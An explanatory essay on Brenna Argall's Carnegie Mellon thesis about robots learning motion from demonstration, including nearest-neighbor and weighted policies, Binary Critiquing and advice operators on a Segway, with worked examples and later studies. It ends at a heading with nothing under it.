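# Brenna Argall's doctoral work on learning robot motion from demonstration and corrective feedback

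## Learning a robot's movements from demonstration

In March 2009 Brenna Argall completed a doctoral thesis in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback*. It covers robots that learn to move by imitating examples, and how a person can improve their movement without reprogramming them. Argall developed her methods with Brett Browning and Manuela Veloso, and tested them in simulation and on a Segway RMP, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance itself.

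Argall described earlier attempts to program the Segway by hand as tedious and as needing a high level of expertise. For example, *Skill Acquisition and Use for a Dynamically-Balancing Soccer Robot* (Browning, Xu and Veloso, 2004) describes an effort to make the Segway play soccer on grass, in mixed teams with people riding ordinary Segways. Much of the software came from the group's earlier soccer robots. The upper layers, which decide where to drive and where to aim a kick, needed only minor changes. The lowest layer, the "skills" that produce the motion itself, did not carry over, because a balancing robot moves differently over short stretches. It must tip forward before it can speed up, so it reaches a commanded speed late and with some wobble. Someone therefore had to adjust each skill's numerical settings by trial, which Browning and colleagues call notoriously error-prone and slow,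 and settings that suit one robot or surface rarely suit another.

The researchers considered reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves its numerical score by trial and error, but set it aside mainly because training took too long. They found it easy to drive the robot by remote control through roughly the right motion, even though the robot had to balance, so a person could demonstrate the motion without being able to write down the control rule.

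That observation also informs Argall's aims. In *Learning Robot Motion Control*, a statement of her research goals written after the thesis, her first aim was to reduce what robot programming demands of experts, so that they could build more behaviors and spend less time tuning parameters. Her second was to make it accessible to people who are not roboticists. She argued that this would allow more people to build behaviors, and that a field only engineers can enter develops from the viewpoint of engineers.

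### From recorded moments to a policy

A policy is the rule a robot uses to pick an action based on what it observes. It is written as a mapping π: Z → A, where Z is the set of possible observations and A is the set of possible actions. The input is an observation because the robot never has the full state of the world, only what its sensors pick up. For a skill that drives a robot to a ball, Browning and colleagues used the ball's position relative to the robot (two numbers) as the observation, and a forward speed and a turning speed as the action.

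Learning from demonstration means deriving a policy from recorded examples of a teacher performing the task. As the teacher drives the robot, the computer stores what the robot observed and what it did as an observation-action pair. At 30 pairs a second, the rate of the Segway's control loop, a minute of driving yields 1,800 pairs. The remaining problem is choosing an action when the robot observes something that is not in the record, which in practice is nearly always.

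*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009), published two months after the thesis, groups methods by what the robot learns. The robot can learn a function that maps observations directly to actions. It can learn a model of how the world responds to its actions, and use that model to work out good actions. Or it can learn a plan, a sequence of actions with the conditions under which each applies. The methods in this section are of the first kind. The simplest of them is nearest neighbor, which finds the recorded moment most similar to the present one and copies its action.

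Suppose the robot observes only its distance to a ball and controls only its forward speed. It has three recorded moments from the teacher's demonstration, and the ball is now 1.3 m away.

| Recorded distance | Recorded speed | Gap from 1.3 m | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.84 |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m | 0.38 |
| 3.0 m | 1.6 m/s | 1.7 m | 0.003 |

Nearest neighbor copies the top row and commands 0.4 m/s. But as the robot crosses the 1.5 m mark on its way in, the command drops abruptly from 1.0 to 0.4 m/s, which is a problem for a robot that balances on two wheels.

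Locally weighted averaging blends the recorded actions instead, and gives similar moments more say. Browning and colleagues compute

â(z) = Σ K(z, zᵢ) aᵢ / Σ K(z, zᵢ), with K(z, zᵢ) = exp(−|z − zᵢ|² / 2h²).

Here z is the present observation, each (zᵢ, aᵢ) is a recorded pair, and K is a weight that shrinks as the two observations move apart. The bandwidth h sets how fast it shrinks. The weights in the table use h = 0.5 m, and the blended command is (0.84 × 0.4 + 0.38 × 1.0 + 0.003 × 1.6) / 1.223, or about 0.59 m/s. At 1.5 m the same formula gives 0.71 m/s, with no jump on either side. A very small h turns the formula back into nearest neighbor, while a very large h makes the robot drive at the average of all the recorded speeds, 1.0 m/s, wherever the ball is. Browning and colleagues picked one value of h by hand for the whole skill, so the method still needed a little manual tuning.

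They checked the method in a simulator, where they could measure its errors exactly. The teacher was a hand-written program that drove a small robot to a ball. It supplied twelve demonstrations, from four starting points with three headings each. They then tested the learned policy from positions that were not in the demonstrations. In five timed runs, the policy took an average of 0.81 seconds to reach the ball, compared with 0.79 for the program, and was faster in two of the runs. That is a good result from twelve examples, but weak evidence about the Segway. The simulated robot did not have to balance, the program lacked a human driver's inconsistency, and the test positions all lay inside the area the demonstrations covered.

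### Why a demonstrated policy fails

*Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction* (Argall, Sauser and colleagues, 2010) lists three problems that can make a policy learned from demonstration go wrong: sparse data, a suboptimal demonstrator, and poor correspondence between teacher and robot. The 2009 survey covers the same problems.

When data are sparse, the robot meets situations that no example covers. If the ball in the example above is 10 m away, all three weights are tiny, but the formula divides by their sum, which scales them back up. The result is 1.6 m/s, the speed recorded at 3 m, with no indication that the closest example is 7 m off. Browning and colleagues knew that the method becomes unpredictable outside the recorded data, so their system commands zero speed and warns the operator when the sum of the weights falls too low. But they relied mainly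 on making sure that the demonstrations surrounded every situation in which the skill would run.

This is feasible for a narrow skill, but the number of examples needed grows quickly. Two observed numbers with ten levels each have a hundred combinations, and six have a million, while most of the 1,800 observation-action pairs in a minute of driving are nearly identical to their neighbors. Small errors also compound. A slightly wrong action carries the robot slightly off the teacher's path, where there are fewer examples and the next action is likely to be worse.

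Argall's framework lets the teacher give feedback on an execution (one run of the task by the robot) without returning the robot to the state where it failed for a new demonstration. This is useful because, as she argues in her thesis, returning a mobile robot to an exact state is difficult and often impossible. For example, it is much harder to put a Segway back in mid-turn at the same speed and lean than to put it back on the same patch of floor.

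Imperfect teaching is a separate problem that more data may not fix. Browning and colleagues assume that the human's commands are noisy samples from some fixed function of what the robot observes. If the noise is random, averaging removes much of it, but it doesn't remove consistent habits, so a robot whose teacher always brakes late will also brake late. The weights are positive and, after the division, add up to one, so the blended speed always stays within the range of the recorded speeds. For example, the robot will never exceed 1.6 m/s if its teacher never did.

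Good demonstrations can also cause trouble. If a teacher steers around a post on the left in one demonstration and on the right in the next, both are fine, but their average is a straight line into the post. Averaging assumes that a single function describes what the teacher did, which is not true here. Nearest neighbor avoids averaging, but it may switch sides halfway.

Larger datasets have not solved this problem. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a spoon from people who sometimes grip it by the edge of its head. A person may be able to hold the spoon that way, but it tends to slip out of the robot's grip. According to the paper, even experts can find it hard to tell which demonstrations are unreliable. This is a problem for any method that relies on a person to spot the bad parts.

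Correspondence is poor when the teacher's body or controls differ from the robot's, so that an action that works for one does not work for the other. Argall, Chernova and colleagues separate two questions: whether the recording holds exactly what the teacher observed and did (the record mapping), and whether the robot itself would observe and could do what was recorded (the embodiment mapping). Motion sensors worn by a person reaching for a cup may record the movement exactly, yet the robot may be unable to reproduce it because its arm has different joints and lengths. *Learning from Observation*, a 2025 survey, states that copying a teacher's actions state by state requires, in theory, that teacher and learner have identical sets of actions, and that each action has the same chances of leading to each next state for both. The survey calls the resulting limitations severe.

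Remote control removes most of this difficulty for the Segway, because the teacher's commands are the robot's own, they drive its wheels, and its sensors record the demonstration. Some difficulty remains because the teacher could see the whole field, while the soccer robot's only sensor for the outside world was a color camera. When she steers toward a ball that the camera has lost, the record pairs her action with an observation that doesn't include the ball, which was her reason for steering that way.

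### Changing the data or changing the function

A second round of demonstrations by the same late-braking teacher produces more late braking. In her thesis proposal, *Peer-Advising* (November 2007), Argall therefore added an explicit improvement phase after the demonstrations, in which a person advises the robot. She distinguished "data-advising", which modifies the set of recorded pairs, from "function-advising", which changes only the function that turns the pairs into actions.

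In the ball example, the robot drives at 0.59 m/s when the ball is 1.3 m away, and the teacher thinks this is too fast. She could add a new pair, 1.3 m with 0.4 m/s, which would lower the blended command to 0.50 m/s. Or she could halve the weight of the pair recorded at 2.0 m, which would lower it to 0.51 m/s. But if the right speed is 0.3 m/s, no reweighting can reach it, because the slowest recorded speed is 0.4 m/s, whereas a new pair can hold any speed. Halving the weight of the 2.0 m pair also unintentionally speeds up the robot when the ball is 2.5 m away, from 1.29 to 1.39 m/s. Adding the new pair changes the speed at nearby distances too, though at 2.5 m it slows the robot slightly, to 1.25 m/s.

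One of Argall's two main methods works on the function, and the other works on the data. The first is critique, in which a teacher marks the bad parts of an execution. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) introduced it in March 2007 in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*. The second method, presented in *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2008), uses advice operators to turn a named correction into new recorded pairs.

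At the time of the proposal, Argall had a preliminary algorithm that did some of both, and had tried it in simulation and on the Segway. She reported that with advice the robot could do better than the demonstrations it had learned from, whereas ordinary learning from demonstration is limited by the demonstrator's ability. This is consistent with the ceiling on recorded speeds, because a robot can outperform its teacher while staying within the range of her commands if the advice removes the worst parts of her demonstrations and keeps the best.

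In the proposal, Argall calls the robot's adviser a "peer", meaning someone who can carry out the robot's motion task herself and evaluate the robot by the measures that apply to her own executions. A peer does not need to know how to program, which fits the proposal's emphasis on people outside robotics; the later statement of aims put experts first. However, someone who can see that the robot has parked crookedly but could not park it herself is not a peer, although marking the bad part of a run would seem to need only her judgment. In the abstract of the finished thesis, Argall writes of a teacher instead of a peer.

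## Marking the bad parts of a robot's performance

A teacher can mark the bad part of an execution without knowing what the robot should have done instead or how it picked its actions. An algorithm that Argall and colleagues published in 2007 uses these marks to change the policy. *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2009) calls it Binary Critiquing because each mark has only two possible values. In the terms of Argall's proposal, it is function-advising, so it doesn't change the recorded observation-action pairs.

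### From a mark to a different action

The robot starts with a set of demonstrations and a nearest-neighbor policy, so every action it takes is a copy of one recorded action. The teacher and the robot then work in rounds:

1. The robot performs the task under its current policy.
2. The teacher reviews the run and marks stretches of it as good or bad.
3. For each bad stretch, the algorithm looks up the recorded pairs that supplied the robot's actions, and makes those pairs look further away from then on.
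4. The robot tries again, and some of its actions now come from different pairs.

Nearest neighbor makes the third step simple because each action comes from exactly one pair. With the weighted average from the ball example, the algorithm would have to determine how much each of many pairs contributed to a bad action.

To make a pair look further away, the algorithm gives each one a multiplier m, which starts at 1. The robot no longer copies the pair with the smallest distance D between its recorded observation and the present one, but the pair with the smallest m × D. When a pair has supplied an action that the teacher marked as bad, its multiplier rises:

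m ← m + κ/D

Here D is the distance when the teacher made the mark, and κ is a constant that Argall and colleagues set to 0.1. They capped the increase at 1 because κ/D grows without limit as D approaches zero.

Suppose the robot is chasing a ball, and the recorded observation most similar to its current one is at distance 0.2, where distance measures how much two observations differ. The teacher's action at that moment was a gentle turn. A second recorded observation, at distance 0.25, is paired with a sharp turn. The robot copies the gentle turn and misses the ball, and the teacher marks that stretch as bad. The first pair's multiplier rises by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, to 1.5, so its distance now counts as 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The second pair is now closer, so the robot turns sharply the next time it is in the same situation.

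For a pair with no earlier marks, the new distance is D × (1 + κ/D) = D + κ, so one mark adds exactly 0.1 to the pair's distance from the place where the robot went wrong. Below a distance of 0.1, the cap applies and the distance doubles instead. If the alternative had been at 0.45 rather than 0.25, the robot would have needed three marks before it switched.

A mark has a larger or smaller effect from other places, because m multiplies every distance. A pair that the teacher marks down at distance 1.0 gets m = 1.1, which hardly changes how the robot behaves near where the pair was recorded. At distance 0.1, the same mark gives m = 2. This seems sensible, because if the robot had to copy an action from a very different situation, the likely problem is sparse demonstrations, and the action may be fine where the teacher originally used it.

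Multiplying also leaves a pair at distance zero where it is, so no number of marks can stop the robot from copying an action when its observation matches the recorded one exactly. Exact matches are rare with continuous measurements, but the robot still follows a really bad demonstration within a small region, and each mark shrinks that region without eliminating it.

### The ball-interception study

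Argall and colleagues tried the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to intercept a ball. A hand-written program supplied the demonstrations. The robot made 120 practice runs, and a human critiqued 36 of them. The researchers then tested the policy from 100 separate starting conditions.

Before any critique, the robot intercepted the ball in 56% of the test runs. With the final policy it succeeded in 70%, and the mean run time fell from 2.73 to 1.96 seconds. The program that had given the demonstrations succeeded in 62%.

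If we treat the test runs as independent samples, the difference between two of these success rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The robot's improvement of 14 points is twice that, so it is probably real, and the shorter run time also suggests that the robot improved. Its lead of 8 points over the program is only a little more than one standard error, so it could be luck. Comparing individual runs from the same starting conditions could settle the matter better than comparing the two totals. In their 2009 paper, Argall and colleagues report that the robot came to exceed its teacher in both efficiency and success, which makes the result more convincing.

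### How a robot can surpass its demonstrator

A robot can do better than the program it copies, even though Binary Critiquing never adds an action to the record. The program applies one fixed rule to every situation, while the robot can take an action the program used in one situation and use it in another.

Suppose the program turns gently for slow balls and sharply for fast ones, but its threshold is too high, so it turns gently for a medium-speed ball and misses. The robot begins with roughly the same fault, because the recorded moments most similar to a medium-speed ball are the ones with gentle turns. After a few marks, those moments count as further away, and the robot instead copies a sharp turn that the program made for a fast ball. The program would never have turned sharply for a medium-speed ball, even though every action the robot takes is still copied from it.

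The human could see that the robot had missed, and she supplied the information about where to turn sharply. So the robot surpassed its demonstrator, but not everyone who taught it. The study doesn't show how well she could have driven the robot herself, and in principle she could have been worse at it than the program.

There is some evidence that people can usefully critique what they can't do well themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (2010), Judah, Roy and colleagues had ten people train a program to control five soldiers at once in a computer game. The game is too fast for most players to direct each soldier, so the researchers asked for critiques instead of demonstrations. Users could pause a recorded battle, scroll back and forth, and mark actions as good or bad. In half an hour, without the program practicing between critiques, all ten users produced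 a policy that at least broke even, and nine produced one that won by 50 or more hit points (the damage the surviving soldiers could still absorb). After learning by trial and error alone for 500 battles, a program lost narrowly on one of the two maps and won by only 12 points on the other.

### What critique cannot fix

Argall and colleagues report two limits of their method. One is that critique cannot supply an action that is missing from the examples. Suppose neither turn in the worked example is sharp enough. The teacher marks the gentle turn as bad, which raises its distance to 0.30, so the robot uses the sharper turn at 0.25. She marks that as bad too, raising it to 0.35, and the robot goes back to the gentle turn. Another mark raises the gentle turn to 0.40, and the robot switches again. This continues until both pairs count as further away than a third pair. That pair was recorded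 in a less similar situation, and its action may well be worse. The teacher's marks, though all correct, have therefore made the robot's choices less and less relevant to its situation.

The users in Judah and colleagues' study could avoid this problem because each soldier had only ten possible actions, so a user could mark as good an action the program had not taken. A robot that sets its speed and turning rate on a continuous scale has no such list, so a teacher who wants a different action must be able to describe it, which is the purpose of a correction.

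The other limit is that later critiques can undo earlier ones. Argall and colleagues measured success twice from the 120 practice starting conditions. Just after critique, 89 runs succeeded (74.17%), but when they ran the final policy from the same conditions, 86 did (71.67%). This can happen because a pair that supplies a bad action in one run may supply a good one in another, and the multiplier affects both. The net loss of three runs is small, but more than three fixes may have been undone, since later critiques may also have repaired some runs that were still failing.

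The final policy did almost as well from the test starting conditions (70%) as from the practice ones (71.67%), so very little of what it learned was specific to the runs the teacher had seen.

More marks do not always help. Judah and colleagues retrained their program on growing portions of the marks from four of their users. For one user, increasing the portion from half to three quarters lowered the program's score from −86 to −130 when it had no practice of its own. The researchers suggest that some of the added marks were wrong. The program recovered with practice, but Binary Critiquing has no source of information besides the teacher that could outweigh a bad mark. Its update can only raise m, so a teacher who marks a good action as bad can offset the mistake only by marking down the alternatives too.

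### Are people good judges of performance?

Argall and colleagues argue that critique suits human teachers because people are generally better at assigning credit to performances than to algorithms. The teacher judges what she sees and does not have to guess which change to the algorithm would help. This argument contains three claims: marks on a performance are enough to improve a policy, people place those marks accurately, and they do this better than they could adjust the algorithm.

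The experiment supports the first claim for one simple task in simulation. It supports the second only indirectly, because the policy probably wouldn't have improved if most of the marks had been wrong. Judah and colleagues point out that Argall's work on critique included no experiments with end-users, the people for whom the method is meant to be easy. Their own study partly fills that gap, since four of its ten users had no background in computer science.

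Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim most directly in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. They asked 60 people to watch a robot arm try to put colored shapes into matching holes, and to push the arm onto the right path whenever they thought it necessary. Each person watched 64 attempts. The robot was set to succeed on its own in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half.

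| | Poor robot (25%) | Good robot (75%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed corrections that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

These error rates are low, so people mostly judged well. But the task was very easy to judge, because the right hole had the same color as the shape. It is much harder to tell when a robot began to go wrong as it approached a moving ball. The participants also had to decide while the arm was moving. A teacher who reviews a finished run should find judging easier, because she already knows how it ended.

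The pattern of the errors matters more for Binary Critiquing than their overall rate. Wang and colleagues found that people judged the same kind of behavior more harshly when the robot had been good so far. They had expected trust to make people more lenient toward a good robot. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. In Binary Critiquing, an unnecessary mark is probably more harmful than a missed one, because it makes the robot less likely to use a good example. A missed mark leaves the policy as it was, and the teacher can catch the fault in a later run. Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful, because a learning robot may take silence as approval. If teachers using Binary Critiquing behave like Wang and colleagues' participants, they will make more unnecessary marks as the robot improves.

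Noticing that something is wrong is also easier than working out what it is. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had twelve people teach a robot arm to carry a mug across a table. The participants knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid electronics, and avoid people. The robot had not properly learned one of them. In one condition, participants watched the robot perform before giving new demonstrations, and they often focused on the wrong goal. When the robot named the goal it was unsure about, nearly all of them focused on the right one.

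This finding partly supports Argall and colleagues' approach and partly counts against it. It suggests that people struggle to infer what a learner has failed to learn, and Binary Critiquing does not require them to do this. But many of these people didn't see what was wrong with the performance, even though they had watched it and knew what a good one required. A teacher who does not notice that the arm passes too close to a laptop will not mark that stretch as bad.

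None of these studies tests the third claim. A test would need one group to mark performances and another to adjust the algorithm. The closest thing to evidence comes from Browning and colleagues, who found that tuning the Segway's skills by hand was slow and error-prone. They were experts, so other people would presumably find it harder. The 2007 paper assumes, plausibly, that marking is easier than tuning.

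Even if people judge performances well, marking may not be the best use of their time. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared Policy Shaping, a method based on critique, with one in which people tell a learning program what to do. In the experiment with human teachers, telling the program what to do could produce both higher scores and less frustration. Some of Judah and colleagues' users also became frustrated when a practice session left the program with a poor policy that seemed not to reflect their earlier marks. A teacher whose earlier fixes were undone in Binary Critiquing would see much the same thing, and would have no way to tell the robot what she had wanted.

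## Turning a teacher's advice into new training data

A correction specifies what the robot should have done instead. The Segway robot's control loop sends out a forward speed and a turning rate 30 times a second, so correcting one second of motion could mean specifying 60 numbers. A teacher who sees the robot swing wide knows that it should have turned more sharply, but she can't tell whether the 17th turning rate should have been 43 degrees a second or 46. She also can't easily bring the robot back to that state to demonstrate the right motion.

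Argall's solution is to correct the recording of the robot's run. After the run, the teacher picks out the bad part, and the computer changes the actions recorded there.

In *Mobile robot motion control from demonstration and corrective feedback*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2010) name two obstacles to correcting a robot's motion control policy. The actions are continuous, so the teacher has no short list of alternatives to choose from, and the robot selects new actions too often for anyone to comment on each. Advice operators address the continuous actions, and a framework called Focused Feedback for Mobile Robot Policies (F3MRP) addresses the high rate. The Advice-Operator Policy Improvement (A-OPI) algorithm uses both.

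### Advice operators

An advice operator is a function f that takes an observation-action pair (z, a) from the robot's run and returns a corrected pair (z′, a′). The teacher chooses the kind of change by picking an operator by name, and the operator computes the corrected values from what the robot did. Argall and colleagues give "Increase speed" as an example. An operator that raises speed by a tenth would turn 0.5 m/s into 0.55 m/s and 1.0 m/s into 1.1 m/s.

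The corrected action does not have to appear in the demonstrations, which removes the main limit of critique. The robot in the ball example can therefore exceed 1.6 m/s, the fastest its teacher had driven and its previous limit. With the ball 3 m away, the blended command is 1.53 m/s. Raising it by a tenth produces a training example at 1.68 m/s without the teacher having to drive that fast.

In *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2012) let the teacher give several types of feedback through F3MRP. One is approval, which adds an unchanged pair from the robot's run to the training set. They note that approval is equivalent to an operator that changes nothing, f(z, a) = (z, a).

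Approval still affects the policy, because it adds a pair to the training set. Suppose the teacher approves the 0.59 m/s that the robot commands when the ball is 1.3 m away. The command at 1.3 m stays the same, since adding an average to the numbers it came from doesn't change the average. But at 1.5 m the command falls from 0.71 to 0.66 m/s, because the average there now includes the approved speed. Later corrections near that point will also have less effect, because they will be averaged with one more pair.

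### From a marked path to a new policy

A-OPI starts with a policy learned from demonstrations and then works in rounds:

1. The robot performs the task, and the computer records the run.
2. The teacher looks at the robot's path on a screen and selects a segment.
3. She chooses an advice operator.
4. The algorithm applies the operator to every observation-action pair in the segment.
5. It adds the corrected pairs to the training set and derives the policy again.

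With F3MRP, the teacher chooses which observation-action pairs to correct by selecting part of the robot's path on the ground. The computer stores the robot's position and heading with the pair from each moment of the run, so it can look up the pairs that match her selection. She can correct hundreds of pairs at once without needing to see them.

This is more precise than giving the whole run a score. If only part of a run was bad, a single score doesn't show which part. Argall and colleagues compare this to a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm has to work out which actions led to a reward.

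F3MRP can also show the teacher how well the existing data support the robot's choices. This requires deciding how far apart two observations can be before one is no longer a useful guide to the other. Argall and colleagues fitted a Poisson distribution to the distances, because distances never fall below zero and often cluster near it. They estimated its one parameter by sorting the distances into 50 bins of equal width. The display should help the teacher work out what went wrong. If the robot turned badly where it had no similar examples, another demonstration might help, but if it had plenty, the examples are probably at fault. Argall and colleagues used an earlier version of F3MRP without this display in one of their experiments, so the display is helpful but not essential.

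A path on a screen suits a robot that drives, but it would be much less informative for a humanoid with many joints, where the fault may be in an elbow. *Continuing Robot Skill Learning after Demonstration with Human Feedback* (2011) describes separate feedback interfaces for a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Argall's later work on humanoids used correction by touch.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot turns too sharply for one second on its way to a target. The teacher selects that second, which contains 30 pairs, and chooses "turn less", an operator that multiplies each turning rate by 0.8. These numbers are illustrative.

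| Moment | Forward speed | Recorded turning rate | Corrected turning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 m/s | 40°/s | 32°/s |
| 15 | 0.8 m/s | 50°/s | 40°/s |
| 30 | 0.7 m/s | 45°/s | 36°/s |

The observations and forward speeds stay the same. The training set gains 30 pairs and keeps all the original demonstrations, a process Argall calls data-advising.

In experiments in the 2012 paper, Argall and colleagues used locally weighted averaging, which computes each action from the training set when the robot needs it. Adding the pairs to that set therefore updates the robot's behavior without a separate training step.

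However, the robot will not turn at exactly 40°/s the next time it is in the same situation as at moment 15. Suppose the pairs that produced the original 50°/s have a total weight of 10, and the new pairs have a total weight of 15 and average 40°/s. The new command is (10 × 50 + 15 × 40) / 25 = 44°/s. If the teacher chooses "turn less" again, the operator scales 44°/s to about 35°/s. If this second set of new pairs also has a total weight of 15, the command becomes (25 × 44 + 15 × 35) / 40, or about 41°/s. The old examples lose influence gradually, and each further correction changes the policy less. A single wrong correction therefore does less harm, but a badly wrong habit takes several rounds to fix.

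Another complication is that the operator changes the recorded actions but not the recorded states that followed them. If the robot turns at 80% of its old rate for a second, it ends up facing about 9° away from where it ended up the first time. The last few corrected pairs therefore describe situations slightly different from the ones the robot will be in. They may still be useful, since the policy generalizes to similar situations. But nobody has performed the corrected motion, so the teacher only finds out whether it works when the robot tries it.

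### Building a set of operators

In the 2012 paper, Argall and colleagues list nine operators. Six are baseline operators, and the researchers built the other three by combining existing ones, a method they call operator-scaffolding. For example, a composite for taking a bend more carefully could first reduce the speed and then the turning rate.

The order in which operators are applied can change the result. Take a speed of 1.0 m/s, one operator that multiplies speed by 1.1, and another that adds 0.2 m/s. Multiplying first gives 1.0 × 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.30 m/s, and adding first gives (1.0 + 0.2) × 1.1 = 1.32 m/s. The difference is negligible here, but it can be important. If one operator sets the turning rate to zero and another adds 10°/s, the robot turns at 10°/s when the addition comes last and drives straight when it comes first. Argall and colleagues note that composition is not "transitive",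 by which they apparently mean not commutative, the usual term when order matters. Operators that change different parts of the action, such as speed and turning rate, can usually be applied in either order.

A name like "increase speed" does not specify how large the change should be, and too large a change would be physically impossible. At 30 pairs a second, a jump from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s between consecutive pairs would require an acceleration of 15 m/s², about one and a half times that of a falling object. Argall and colleagues therefore limit the size of a change with a rate of change for each dimension of the action and a maximum. The maximum comes from the robot's physical constraints or its control system. If the robot has no defined rate of change, they suggest using the average rate in the demonstrations.

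That is a sensible default, because the robot has already changed its speed or turning rate that quickly. But it makes the size of the corrections depend on how the teacher drove. If she drove very gently, each correction will be small and she'll need more of them.

### Correction or more demonstrations?

The obvious alternative to A-OPI is to give the robot more demonstrations. If that works just as well, there is little reason to build operators and a display.

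Argall and colleagues made this comparison in their 2008 paper, which introduced A-OPI. The Segway RMP had to drive to a specified place, a task called spatial positioning. Teacher corrections improved the policy's success and accuracy. Its performance was "similar or superior" to that of policies given more demonstrations instead.

In the 2012 paper, Argall and colleagues found that feedback improved the policy more effectively than further demonstrations did, and with smaller datasets. The two methods also produced data in different areas of the state and action spaces, meaning they covered different situations and actions.

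The difference in coverage probably explains much of the result. A teacher who demonstrates the task again drives her own path, which may never pass through the places where the robot makes mistakes. Corrections start from the robot's own run, so they cover the places its current policy takes it. This should help with compounding errors.

Corrections produce smaller datasets because a teacher usually corrects only part of a run but demonstrates all of it. At 30 pairs a second, a ten-second demonstration adds 300 pairs, most of which may repeat what the robot already does well, while a correction to one second adds 30. Argall and colleagues note, however, that a teacher may correct an entire run or demonstrate only the beginning of one. A smaller dataset saves memory and computation but not necessarily the teacher's time, since she may need longer to review a path and choose an operator than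 to drive the robot for ten seconds.

In the 2012 paper, one of the authors gave both the demonstrations and the feedback. Using a single teacher makes the comparison fairer in one respect, since the difference can't come from one person being a better teacher than another. But an author knows what each operator does to the data and may well have helped write it. That knowledge helps a lot in choosing corrections but hardly at all in driving the robot by remote control. I therefore think the result is good evidence that corrected data can be more useful than additional demonstrations, but weak evidence that a newcomer would do better with operators than with a joystick.

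### Tasks that nobody has demonstrated

Corrections can also help build new behavior. Long tasks are hard to demonstrate because the teacher has to get every part right in a single run. In *Learning mobile robot motion control from demonstrated primitives and human feedback*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) had the robot learn simple movements, called motion primitives, and combine them into a task that no teacher had demonstrated. In *Teacher feedback to scaffold and refine demonstrated motion primitives*, Argall, Veloso and Browning (2011) call the algorithm Feedback for Policy Scaffolding.

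The robot first learns each primitive from demonstrations, and the teacher corrects the primitive until it works well. The robot then combines the primitives to attempt the complete task, and the teacher corrects that as well.

The second stage is needed even if every primitive already works, because combining primitives can cause faults that would never show up while the teacher was working on them one at a time. Suppose the robot has to drive around a winding course, and has learned separately to drive straight and to turn. It drives straight at 1.5 m/s, but all the demonstrations of turning began at between 0.4 and 0.8 m/s. The robot therefore enters the first bend much too fast, in a situation that none of its turning examples cover. To correct this, the teacher can select the end of the straight and choose an operator that lowers the speed.

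Argall and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation. The robot learned to perform the task without a demonstration of it, and feedback improved its success, speed and efficiency. The researchers conclude that feedback helped them develop the policy and made developing it possible, so by their account the demonstrated primitives alone were not enough.

They also suggest that primitives could be reused in several tasks, making complex policies faster to develop. This seems likely to work when a correction improves a primitive in general, but it is less clear when the correction suits only one task. If the teacher slows the robot at the end of every straight because a bend follows, the same primitive will be needlessly slow on a course that ends with a straight. The simulated robot also didn't have to balance, and moving smoothly from one primitive to another is presumably harder for a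 Segway.

### Who designs the operators?

Someone who understands the robot's actions and limits has to write the operators before a teacher can use them. This seems at odds with the method's aim of reducing the need for expertise. A teacher also can't make a change that no operator covers, much as a critic can't correct a robot that has no good action to copy.

Composites partly solve this problem. Six baseline operators allow 30 ordered combinations of two different operators, and many more of three, although plenty of these would be useless or duplicates. Choosing the segment adds flexibility. An operator that lowers speed doesn't include the condition "near the target", but the teacher can get much the same effect by applying it only to that part of the path. Composites still can't change a part of the action that no baseline operator changes, so if all six operators change only speed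 and turning, no combination of them will correct a kick.

The expert's work also applies to more tasks than tuning each skill by hand would, because an operator that changes turning rate can be used in any task where the robot turns. This fits Argall's first aim, to reduce the demands on experts.

Recent research supports the general idea of asking people for a direction of change. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) argue that relative feedback such as "more to the left" is a good compromise between demonstrations, which can be hard to collect, and good-or-bad judgments, which contain little information. They use relative feedback to guide reinforcement learning, so their results don't test A-OPI, but their reasons apply to it equally well.

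A language model can now do part of what an operator does. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) presents OLAF, a system in which a person stops the robot and says what it should have done. GPT-4 then suggests new actions for the recorded moments before the stop, and the robot learns from the relabeled recording. As in A-OPI, the new training data come from the robot's mistakes, but nobody has to write a list of operators first.

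One experiment tested how much the spoken corrections contribute. The researchers left out the parts of the recordings in which the human had taken over, and trained the robot on its own runs and the original demonstrations. OLAF did best with detailed directional instructions, such as telling the robot to move left to grasp the cup. It did less well with short ones like "Move closer to the cup", which leave the language model to work out the direction. It did worse still with no spoken correction, but still beat a robot that imitated its own unaltered runs. The language model therefore produced some of the improvement without spoken correction, but the robot learned most when the person's instructions were about as specific as "turn less".

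*ORPA* (2026) generates corrections without a teacher reviewing each failure. It takes successful demonstrations of a robot arm, shifts the objects by set amounts to imitate common errors, and labels each case by the direction of the shift. It then pairs the altered observations with actions from the original demonstrations. This produces a lot of training data with little effort, but only for errors that the designers thought to imitate. Designers using A-OPI don't have to predict the robot's mistakes, but they do have to predict which kinds of change might fix them.

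## What correction asks of the human teacher

A correction helps only if the teacher can express the fix, the fix is usually right, and fixing one run improves later runs. With advice operators, a teacher can express only the changes that someone has written an operator for. One of the authors did the teaching in Argall's comparison of correction with further demonstrations, so the results are little evidence of how reliable other teachers would be.

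### Correcting a robot by touch

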